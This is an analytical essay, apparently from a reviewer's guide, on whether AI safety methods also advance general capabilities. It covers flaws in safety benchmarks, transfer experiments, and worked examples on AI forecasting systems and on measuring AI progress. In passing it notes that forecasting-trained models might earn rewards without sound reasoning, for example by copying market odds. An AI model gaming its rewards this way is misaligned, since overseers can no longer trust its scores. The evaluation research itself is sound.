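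The marking method mattered too. Tests that used a language model as the marker tended to rank models alike, whatever the tests were supposed to measure. In a statistical comparison that separated these tests from all others, a shared marking method strongly predicted agreement, but a shared concept did not. If a paper uses the same kind of marking to measure both Δs and Δc, a reviewer has reason to be cautious, because the shared marking alone may make the two scores move together.

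### Whether Δs means less harm

A method with a large excess on a test that doesn't follow capability may still reduce little harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those justified the distinction. Eighty-one per cent of the benchmarks covered only risks that researchers already knew about and had defined in advance.

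A pass rate also ignores how often the danger comes up in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

Calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxic content. Requests involving hate or toxic content were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations, so the estimated frequency of harmful answers to them was about six times as high. Raising either refusal rate by one point would give the same Δs but quite different benefits. The correction does not account for how serious each harmful answer would be, and it depends on people continuing to make the same kinds of request.

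### Does work on the test make models better?

Correlations across models show whether more capable models score higher on a safety test, but not whether work on that test makes models more capable, which is what a reviewer of spillover usually wants to know. Taller schoolchildren know more words because they are older, but teaching a child vocabulary won't make the child taller. Similarly, TruthfulQA scores rise with general capability, yet training a model only on its questions might teach it little else. Conversely, jailbreak resistance barely rises with capability, but a new defence against jailbreaks might turn out to be useful for training models in general.

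To find out, researchers have to intervene. In a transfer experiment, they take one model, train a copy of it on the narrow task and test both versions on unrelated tasks. It helps to train another copy for the same length of time on something irrelevant, because further training of any kind can change a model. The spillover is then the difference between the two trained copies:

Transfer = score after training on the narrow task − score after irrelevant training

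Researchers have run few such experiments on safety tasks, but they have studied a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in some detail. It trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or computer code. Two studies from 2025 tested how far the gains spread, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first compared 18 open-weight models before and after such training. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on tasks like those in their training and lost 3.2 points on other tasks. Results on the other tasks varied widely. Six of the 18 models improved, one by 24 points, while another fell by 28. The models had also received different training, so the comparison could not isolate the cause.

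Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They made three copies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained one on mathematics, one on coding and one on knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems and the same method and settings for each. None of the copies made a statistically significant gain across the tasks outside its own area, and the mathematics and coding copies got significantly worse on them. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in its own area and lost 1.8 elsewhere.

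Despite the overall loss, the mathematics copy improved at coding, and existing models trained on one of these subjects had tended to improve at the other. The losses came in law, medicine and finance. Mathematics and coding both proceed by strict steps, which probably explains why skill in one helps with the other. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different model with 3 billion parameters, that model's scores outside mathematics rose by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points. So even their own results don't rule out general spillover.

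Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, reported much more transfer. They built a library of over 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of puzzle at a time. Training only on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 24 to 53 per cent and its geometry score from 1 to 23 per cent. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered its score on one set of visual puzzles.

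The gains were smaller on tests from outside the library. After training on the library's mathematics puzzles, the same model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a similar model from another company gained 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, both gained only 0.5 points, which is less than the margin of error.

Differences in the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Algebra, geometry and algorithmic puzzles resemble one another much more than coding resembles law. Answer format may also matter, because a model that learns to present its answers properly could score higher on every category of puzzle without reasoning any better. Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded the model partly for using the required format, and they attribute the rapid early progress partly to this. They left formatting points out of the final scores, but a correct answer in the wrong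 format might still have counted as wrong. Training a copy of the model only on the format would have shown how much learning the format contributed.

These results most likely mean that training helps with tasks that need similar reasoning and helps little with others. Training models to spot bugs in code would then probably make them somewhat better at programming generally, while training them to refuse requests for weapons advice probably would not. However, both studies used small models, and Hu and colleagues found that larger versions gained more in the area they were trained on than outside it. Neither pattern may hold for the largest models, which companies train on many subjects at once.

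Safety researchers can often run a transfer experiment with little extra work. For example, Chen and colleagues ran tests to check that their agents' alignment methods had not made a model worse, and the same tests would show any scores that rose.

### Common errors

**Too few models.** Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. When two scores are unrelated, 95 per cent of samples will give a ρ between roughly −0.75 and 0.75 with seven models, −0.44 and 0.44 with 20, and −0.31 and 0.31 with 40. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless actions and refusing harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. For another pair of scores, a correlation of 0.85 over their first nine models fell to 0.16 over 20.

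**One developer dominating.** The ranges above assume that each model is independent evidence, but models from one company share data and training methods. If a company supplies half of the sample, the result may mostly describe that company. Recalculating with one developer removed at a time tests for this. When Wang and colleagues did so for the correlation of +0.02, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. A paper that reports b without this check does not show how stable it is.

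**Saturated tests.** Once most models get nearly full marks, a test can't measure further improvement, so Δc may appear to be zero when it isn't. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 22 models refused every request when tested with a single jailbreak prompt, but no model had a perfect score when they averaged the results over three different prompts. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median model. Many general benchmarks from 2022 are now too easy for leading models, so a reviewer who repeats an old measurement of Δc should first check that current models still score differently on the benchmark.

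**A score that rewards the wrong behaviour.** Δs can rise without any gain in safety. In R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. The official score combines two things: how many unsafe records the model catches and how often its warnings are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527 this gives 0.690, higher than the scores of five real models that did distinguish the two kinds of record. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incapable model can get a good safety score. As that model becomes more capable, its score will fall even if it attempts harmful tasks just as often.

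**Later reuse.** The numbers in this section measure each method only as it was tested, so they leave out the effects of later reuse. Adversarial training would have had a negative Δc on image classifiers and a positive one on language models. The way researchers use benchmarks also changes. Early researchers on image corruption, such as blur and noise, proposed safety metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work drifted towards simpler scores that rise with accuracy. The puzzle library of Stojanovski and colleagues is free to download and can generate practically unlimited training problems, so its largest effect on capabilities may come from models that other people train with it.

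A measurement can cover a method's obvious uses, though not the ones nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and Mazeika's second step covers whether a method "can be used" to increase general capabilities, not just whether it did so in the researchers' own experiment. Applying that step to adversarial training would have meant trying it on at least one language model before reporting that it reduces accuracy.

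## Worked example: AI systems that forecast world events, 2022 to 2026

The Autocast project is a good test of the x-risk sheet because its authors published their answers in 2022, and those answers can now be checked against other researchers' later results. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 forecasting questions. Hendrycks and Mazeika, two of the paper's ten authors, designed the sheet and also helped to fill it in.

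The questions came from three public forecasting tournaments: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Some are true or false, some are multiple-choice, and some ask for a number or a date, such as when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen. Participants can revise their forecasts until a question closes, and the "crowd forecast" combines their latest estimates.

A test on past events is fair only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Zou and colleagues therefore built an archive of more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by date, so that they could give a model only the news available at the time of each forecast. They trained models on questions that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 and tested them on later ones.

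They compared three kinds of model. T5, a standard language model, saw only the question. A "static" model also read the ten most relevant articles. A "temporal" model read one article for each day the question was open, and learned from the crowd's daily forecasts as well as the final outcome. The combined score was

Score = (true/false accuracy + multiple-choice accuracy − numerical error) / 2

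with all three parts in per cent, so a perfect forecaster would get 100.

| Model | Smallest version | Middle version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, without news | 32.4 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Static, with news | 33.5 | 37.4 | 40.6 |
| Temporal, with news | 35.8 | 37.6 | 40.1 |

Random guessing scored 18.8 and the human crowd scored 82.5. Larger models did better when they had news to read, but size made little difference to T5. These results suggested, as early as 2022, that general progress would improve forecasting without any special effort, as long as the models could look things up.

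Calibration error was 40 per cent for the largest static model, 17 per cent for the temporal model and 8 per cent for the crowd. The largest static model and the temporal model had nearly the same combined score, so learning from the crowd seems to have made the probabilities more trustworthy without making the model more accurate, though the two models also differed in design. A safety researcher would hope for this kind of gain.

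### The sheet as Zou and colleagues filled it in

Zou and colleagues claim under item 1 that forecasting systems could settle factual questions behind political decisions, and so help institutions cope with the turbulence that AI may cause. The indirect benefit they give under item 3 is that better forecasts improve decisions, which makes conflict less likely and so reduces the pressure to turn AI into weapons. Under item 4 they suggest that forecasts could help leaders avoid moments that might set off a large war.

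The experiments in the Autocast paper test only whether models can forecast. Reducing risk also depends on leaders asking useful questions and acting on the answers, and no result on Autocast could confirm that they would. The paper also lists persuasive or manipulative AI as a hazard that the work reduces directly. That seems generous, since a forecast can protect people from manipulation only if they consult it and believe it.

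Zou and colleagues left items 5 to 8 empty, and two of those answers are open to challenge. Item 5 is doubtful because of its leading-edge condition. The largest forecasting model had 4.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), yet they used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to write negated copies of the true/false questions. Training and testing such a large model would have been expensive, but the result was still untested at the leading edge, and they gave no explanation.

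The paper did explain its answer to item 7, on human reliability. It argues that training needs only the outcomes and that the eventual systems will not depend on human forecasters. That is true of the goal, but the temporal model, which had by far the better calibration, learned from the crowd's forecasts, so the paper's best calibration result did rely on people.

Leaving the other two boxes empty still looks right. In 2022 nobody had good reason to call it implausible that AI could clearly beat people at forecasting (item 6), and accurate forecasts are worth paying for (item 8).

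On spillover, Zou and colleagues ticked item 12, General Goals, because the work helps with general prediction and therefore planning. They quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun for item 10: "prediction is the essence of intelligence." They left item 11 empty, which was reasonable because few capabilities researchers worked on forecasting world events at the time. They wrote for item 14 that the research "does advance the study of narrow AI systems", which is effectively a yes, since the item covers safety gains that come with advances in the study of AI.

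They left item 13 empty because IQ predicts forecasting ability in people but "not overwhelmingly so", and hardly at all at the extremes. They added that people can partly learn the skill of forecasting near-term political events. This argument is weaker than it looks. When researchers study only people at one end of a scale, a correlation shrinks even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. If the correlation in the whole population is r, and the selected group has only a fraction u of the population's spread in IQ, the correlation within the group is about

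r_group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For example, suppose intelligence and forecasting skill have a correlation of 0.5 in the full population. In a group whose standard deviation in intelligence is 40% of the population's, the correlation would be about 0.22. Intelligence can therefore be a weak predictor of forecasting skill among very intelligent people and a strong predictor overall. A reviewer of AI systems should care about the whole range, because models differ greatly in ability. The fact that forecasting can be learned is better evidence that it is partly separate from intelligence.

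Item 9 gives the most unusual answer. Zou and colleagues say the relation between forecasting and general capabilities is "currently unclear". They recommend building better forecasting systems without changing the model's general representations (its internal picture of the world). If it is still hard to avoid advancing general capabilities, they suggest that safety researchers stop working on the problem.

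### How good AI forecasters had become by late 2026

The main public test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to Epoch AI, the test combines "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with "dataset" questions, which a program generates from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Because the events have not happened yet, a model can't have memorised the answers.

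In the summer of 2024, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still clearly ahead of AI models. They had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better) in a test that summer, while the general public's median forecast scored 0.121 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.122 (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*).

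The institute announced in July 2026 that the gap had probably closed, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It claimed that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, not that they were better.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the serious objection that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the dispute, but the institute also acknowledges the limitation.

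*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench's market questions, where entrants receive the current market price along with the question. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None beat it reliably after a correction for the number of tests, though the superforecasters' median was one of the two entries that came close. Without a correction, 527 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 26 apparent differences by luck. On these questions, an AI system could approach superforecasters by staying near the price.

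Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI bots with its own professional forecasters on new questions each season, so the human baseline is not out of date. The bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie, fell from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. It then rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

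An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported that month. The cup attracts hundreds of entrants, but they are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months.

Together, these results make rough parity on short-range questions likely. They provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, which matter more to many institutions. They also omit most questions leaders would want to ask. A government usually needs a conditional forecast, such as what would happen to crime if it cut police funding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts the blog's author consulted thought AI was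 still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

### General progress as a cause of better forecasts

Much of the improvement came from the same scaling of language models that improved AI elsewhere, according to the Hindustan Times. The cup's result supports this view. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

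Specialised systems still have a lead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) estimated that extra forecasting software put a system about nine months ahead of an ordinary model, but that figure was already nine months old. By November, Astral Codex Ten put the lead at about six months. If that is right, T_default − T_method in the earlier formula for a method's benefit is about half a year, and specialised forecasting research would bring good forecasts only slightly earlier than general progress would. Its safety benefit would therefore be modest unless it produced something lasting. Any harm from bringing forecasting ability forward would be modest for the same reason.

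Forecasting scores correlate positively with general capability, but not especially strongly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested models on the strategy game Freeciv. Each model read a report on a game in progress and forecast later events, so the researchers could score long-range forecasts immediately. Across 30 models, the ranking on yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index and 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another in *Safetywashing*. Forecasting in the game therefore seems to draw partly on general ability and partly on something else, although random error in either test would also lower the correlation.

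Newer models don't forecast better in every setting. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Like T5 in 2022, the models saw only the question, with no news or search. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, not far below the 0.216 that a forecaster would get by giving the same average probability every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1. General progress has plausibly improved forecasting mainly by making models better at finding and using evidence.

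In some settings, more capable models forecast worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked for a full range of outcomes instead of a yes-or-no probability. They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, y is the actual value, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold. If a model gives a 10 per cent chance that cases of a disease will exceed a million, and the true figure is 1,000, its penalty is at least 0.1² for each unit between 1,000 and a million, or about 10,000 in total. Its Brier score on the single question of whether cases will exceed 2,000 would be at most 1.

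In the Freeciv games, the correlation between capability and accuracy on this measure was +0.67 for the nearest forecasts and −0.42 for the most distant ones. More capable models detected rapid growth and projected it further, so when growth stopped, their upper estimates were much too high. On yes-or-no questions in the same games, the correlation was +0.45, so a benchmark that used only such questions would not have shown this failure.

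To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them. The correlation was −0.62 in these epidemics and +0.61 when growth was linear before a similar fall, so the combination of accelerating growth and a sudden reversal seems to be responsible. The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation, but not in influenza, where outbreaks overshot less.

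Telling the models what the data described helped only sometimes. Naming the country and start date of the COVID-19 data made capable models better again, but naming the hyperinflation episodes had no effect. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end Brazil's inflation, but still extrapolated the trend and gave median estimates about seven million times too high. The models scored between 114 and 155 on the Epoch index, so stronger models may behave differently.

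This failure is a promising subject for safety researchers who work on forecasting. If general progress makes long-range forecasts of explosive growth worse, a method that fixes them is less likely to duplicate what general progress would achieve anyway. The method would also help forecast pandemics and financial crises, where overestimates and underestimates can both do harm.

### Engineering systems around a model

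All of this concerns how general progress affects forecasting. The stopping condition is instead about whether forecasting research makes models better in general, and testing that requires a transfer experiment.

Much forecasting research builds a harness around an unchanged model. The harness is software that controls what the model reads, how many times it answers and how its answers are turned into a forecast. This is close to what Zou and colleagues recommended. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, and each gives a probability and its reasons. A supervising model looks for disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them. A statistical correction then moves the result away from 50 per cent, because language models' forecasts tend to stay too close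 to it.

The correction, called Platt scaling, works on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

New odds = c × (old odds)^a

The researchers choose a and c so that the corrected forecasts fit past outcomes. If a is 2 and c is 1, the correction raises a forecast of 60 per cent (odds of 1.5) to 69 per cent (odds of 2.25).

Alur and colleagues' system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions from active markets, it did slightly worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's beat the market alone. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against trusting claims of parity from tests on past events, because information from after the event often leaks into the model's searches. Alur and colleagues built a check for such leaks and tested the system on live markets, where it was competitive in a modest sample.

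In this harness, Platt scaling is useful only for probabilities. The independent searches and the supervisor that checks disagreements could help with almost any research task, but other developers already run groups of agents, so the harness probably adds little to general capabilities.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more reusable tool. An agent that searches for a long time fills its working memory with old pages. The paper's agent can "fold" its memory, replacing it with a short summary of its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining tasks, and then continue. On 126 recent Polymarket questions, this method improved the Brier score of a model with no additional training from 0.221 to 0.193. Training the model on examples of folding lowered the score to 0.162, and reinforcement learning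 lowered it further to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market.

By this account, the harness contributed 0.028 of the total gain of 0.074, and changes to the model itself contributed the rest. Those shares are rough because there were so few questions. In the reinforcement learning, another language model judged how well the model searched, used evidence and drew inferences, and rewards were based on those judgments without waiting for the outcome. A model that improved at those things would be a better researcher on any subject. But Chai and colleagues evaluated it only on three forecasting benchmarks, so the size of any such improvement is unknown.

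### Training models on resolved questions

Training a model on forecasting outcomes carries the greater risk of spillover, because it changes the model itself. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model read headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability p. Once the outcome y was known (1 for yes, 0 for no), the model received a reward of −(p − y)².

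That reward is the negative Brier score, so over many events the model does best by reporting the true probability. But a single outcome is a poor measure of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 90 per cent has an average penalty of 0.25. Yet when the event happens, as it does 70 per cent of the time, the overconfident forecast gets the smaller penalty, 0.01 against 0.09.

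This noise caused trouble for the standard version of the training method, which compares several answers to the same question and divides their advantages by the spread of the rewards. The division makes a huge mistake count for little more than a small one, and the model became overconfident, putting 39.3 per cent of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Without the division the share was 7.9 per cent, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote nonsense, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such output.

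Their best system, which combined seven forecasts from the trained model, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151. Calibration also improved, and the system returned over 10 per cent in simulated bets against the market. Turtel and colleagues report no tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The lapses into nonsense suggest that such training could damage other abilities, so it is uncertain whether its effect on them is positive or negative.

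In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further by training agents that do their own research. Each evening their software gave an agent 500 questions, drawn from 72 websites, about events due the next day. The agent had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The following evening, the software looked up the outcomes and used them as rewards. It discarded questions whose answers were not yet available, about 36 per cent.

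After eight days of training, three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration across most subjects. They also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they were trained only on yes-or-no questions. In some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

Han and colleagues conclude that training improved the models' general ability to gather information and reason. But the questions in new formats still required forecasting near-future events. As they acknowledge, the agents could read prediction markets during their searches, and learning to find and copy the odds would raise scores on every subject and format without any improvement in reasoning. The training may therefore have improved general abilities broadly or hardly at all.

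| Work | What the researchers changed | Main result | Tests outside forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | The harness | Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench | None reported |
| Chai and colleagues | The harness, then the model | Brier score from 0.221 to 0.147 | None among the three benchmarks |
| Turtel and colleagues | The model, then combined seven forecasts | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 | None reported |
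| Han and colleagues | The model | Better accuracy and calibration in eight days | None, only other forecasting formats |

Some researchers intend forecasting work to advance general AI capabilities. Lee and colleagues (2025) call for large-scale training of forecasting models and propose building the resulting skill with probabilities into general AI agents and "AI scientists". They also warn that models can earn forecasting rewards too easily without sound reasoning, which would limit what they learn. It is unknown whether their plan would work, but a reviewer can't call this spillover accidental when it is one of the goals.

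### The sheet answered again, and the stopping condition

A reviewer in late 2026 could reasonably answer the tick boxes for this research line as follows.

| Item | 2022 answer | Late 2026 answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Result Fragility | Empty | Tick for training on outcomes | Small models, and results that changed greatly with one setting |
| 6. Problem Difficulty | Empty | Empty | Machines may still surpass people, though general progress did much of the work |
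| 7. Human Unreliability | Empty | Empty, with a note | Outcomes can replace human forecasts, but the benefit depends on how leaders use them |
| 8. Competitive Pressures | Empty | Empty | Traders and companies already pay for forecasts |
| 11. General Tasks | Empty | Tick | ForecastBench now ranks general-purpose models |
| 12. General Goals | Tick | Tick | The agents also search the internet and do research |
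| 13. Correlation With General Aptitude | Empty | Empty, but uncertain | The evidence on people is mixed, and that on AI varies with the task |
| 14. Safety via Capabilities | Effectively yes | Tick | Much of the gain came from general progress |

The answers about capabilities spillover look worse than in 2022, mainly because the field has changed. Zou and colleagues imagined engineers building forecasting systems around existing models. Several groups now train models directly on outcomes, with agents that search and reason on their own, and the first paper's answers don't cover that work.

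**We cannot yet judge whether the stopping condition has been met.** It is met if researchers simply try to engineer better forecasting systems and capabilities externalities are still hard to avoid. Researchers have built better forecasting systems by engineering harnesses. There is no sign that these harnesses have appreciably advanced AI in general, and most of their reusable parts resemble tools that developers already had, so the condition has probably not been met for harnesses alone. Skill gained by training on outcomes could plausibly spread beyond forecasting, but no one has measured whether it does.

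The missing transfer experiment would take little computing power with small models. Han and colleagues used only two graphics processors. Researchers could train the comparison copy to look up known facts with the same search tool, which would show how much forecasting adds beyond practice at searching. The unrelated tests could cover mathematics, coding and general research. Earlier studies of reinforcement learning found the most transfer between similar tasks, so a gain is most likely to appear on the research tests. A result on small models would still need to be checked on a larger one.

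The condition also has no threshold, deadline or person responsible for deciding. "Difficult to avoid" could mean that any gain appears, or that every attempt to prevent one fails. A usable version would specify, before anyone saw the results, which tests to use and how large a gain should end the work.

Even a clear breach might change little. Zou and colleagues addressed safety researchers, but investment firms, startups and university groups now build forecasting systems for their own reasons and would continue if safety researchers stopped. This reduces both the harm and the benefit of one safety researcher's contribution, except on problems that commercial developers have little reason to solve, such as long-range forecasts of rare disasters.

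### Tail risks, delay and overconfidence

Zou and colleagues ended their sheet with warnings that apply even if forecasting has no spillover. They describe forecasting as a way to refine estimates for events with probabilities between about 5 and 95 per cent. Reducing risk often depends more on noticing a danger that nobody has asked about. Automatic question generators do little to help with this. FutureWorld's software, for example, produces about 2,000 candidate questions a day, but it finds them on existing websites using templates that its developers wrote.

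Very unlikely disasters are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster its true probability, q, and another says it is practically impossible. Their expected Brier scores differ by only about q². Telling them apart with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes roughly 16/q independent questions, or 1,600 for a 1 per cent risk and 160,000 for a risk of one in 10,000. An AI system can therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be badly wrong about the catastrophes the x-risk sheet covers.

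Better forecasts can also encourage delay, because a leader with an uncertain forecast may wait for a more reliable one. Preventing a danger is often easiest early on, and by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Zou and colleagues saw this as a reason to reduce exposure to a risk without waiting to estimate it precisely.

Their last concern is that people who use the system will become overconfident. Someone who reads that an event has a 3 per cent chance may treat it as impossible. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, so a forecast can raise their confidence more than their knowledge, and a low estimate of danger can lead them to take bigger risks. This matters more now that forecasts are cheap. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company, FutureSearch, produces one in ten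 minutes for a few dollars.

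## Worked example: research that measures and predicts AI progress

Some forecasters study AI progress by charting how much computing power developers use, writing difficult tests for new models, and estimating when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions mostly suit papers that improve a method or a model, and these researchers usually improve neither. Their work can still add to general capabilities, because developers can use forecasts to decide what to build and tests to set targets, and people and money can move from the research into AI development.

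### Scaling laws as a recipe

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. They trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. For models of the best size for their budget, they found

Loss ∝ C^(−0.057)

where C is the amount of computing that goes into training. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 12 per cent. A developer could now estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

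The paper also covered how to spend the computing. The amount a training run needs is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that N should grow as C^0.73, so most of a larger budget should go on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that N and D should grow equally, each as C^0.5.

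| Rule for ten times the computing | Increase in model size | Increase in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues used their rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training it took about as much computing as training DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In this case, correcting a forecast also produced a better model.

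Item 12 on the sheet fits this research well, since its list of general goals includes efficiency, scalability and optimization. Neither paper was mainly a safety project, so the capabilities gain was hardly a side effect. But the two papers show that a reviewer should check whether a forecast uses quantities that a developer chooses, as C, N and D are. A forecast that only plots progress against the calendar doesn't show developers what to change.

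A published scaling law makes a very large training run look like a safer bet. A commenter under *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that scaling laws don't depend on anyone's will, which makes them more like laws of physics than like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. That is true of the curve itself, but developers decide whether to spend money on larger training runs.

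### FrontierMath's problems and its funder

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the public learned that OpenAI had helped fund it only when the company announced a record score on it.

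Epoch AI later explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December.

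The agreement did not forbid Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch admitted that many of them didn't know. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* claims that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. It also repeats a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation (checking how well its models were doing). Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

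That agreement would leave the more useful kind of access untouched. A few hundred problems add almost nothing to a model's training data, but they can show a developer which of its training methods works best. Suppose a developer has 250 problems with solutions, and one method scores 20 per cent and another 30 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 250 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 250) ≈ 0.038

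so the gap of 10 points is about 2.6 standard errors, enough to choose between them with some confidence. The developer never has to train on a single problem.

Even so, FrontierMath probably sped up OpenAI's research very little. A company that can commission 300 problems from Epoch could hire mathematicians to write 300 others. The arrangement more clearly made the benchmark a less fair comparison, because only OpenAI could study most of the problems.

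### Time horizons as a target

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, publishes one of the best-known charts of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model would complete half the time. This is not how long the model can run unattended. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

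METR's curve for each model can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Readers who take the headline figure as a measure of what a model does reliably can be wrong by a factor of ten.

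METR keeps most of its tasks private. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that 34 of 228 tasks are public, and their listings include a request that developers not train on them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes four levels of privacy for the tasks in METR's main set, starting with those that only METR has seen. When METR tests an open-weight model through an outside provider, the provider must not retain any data.

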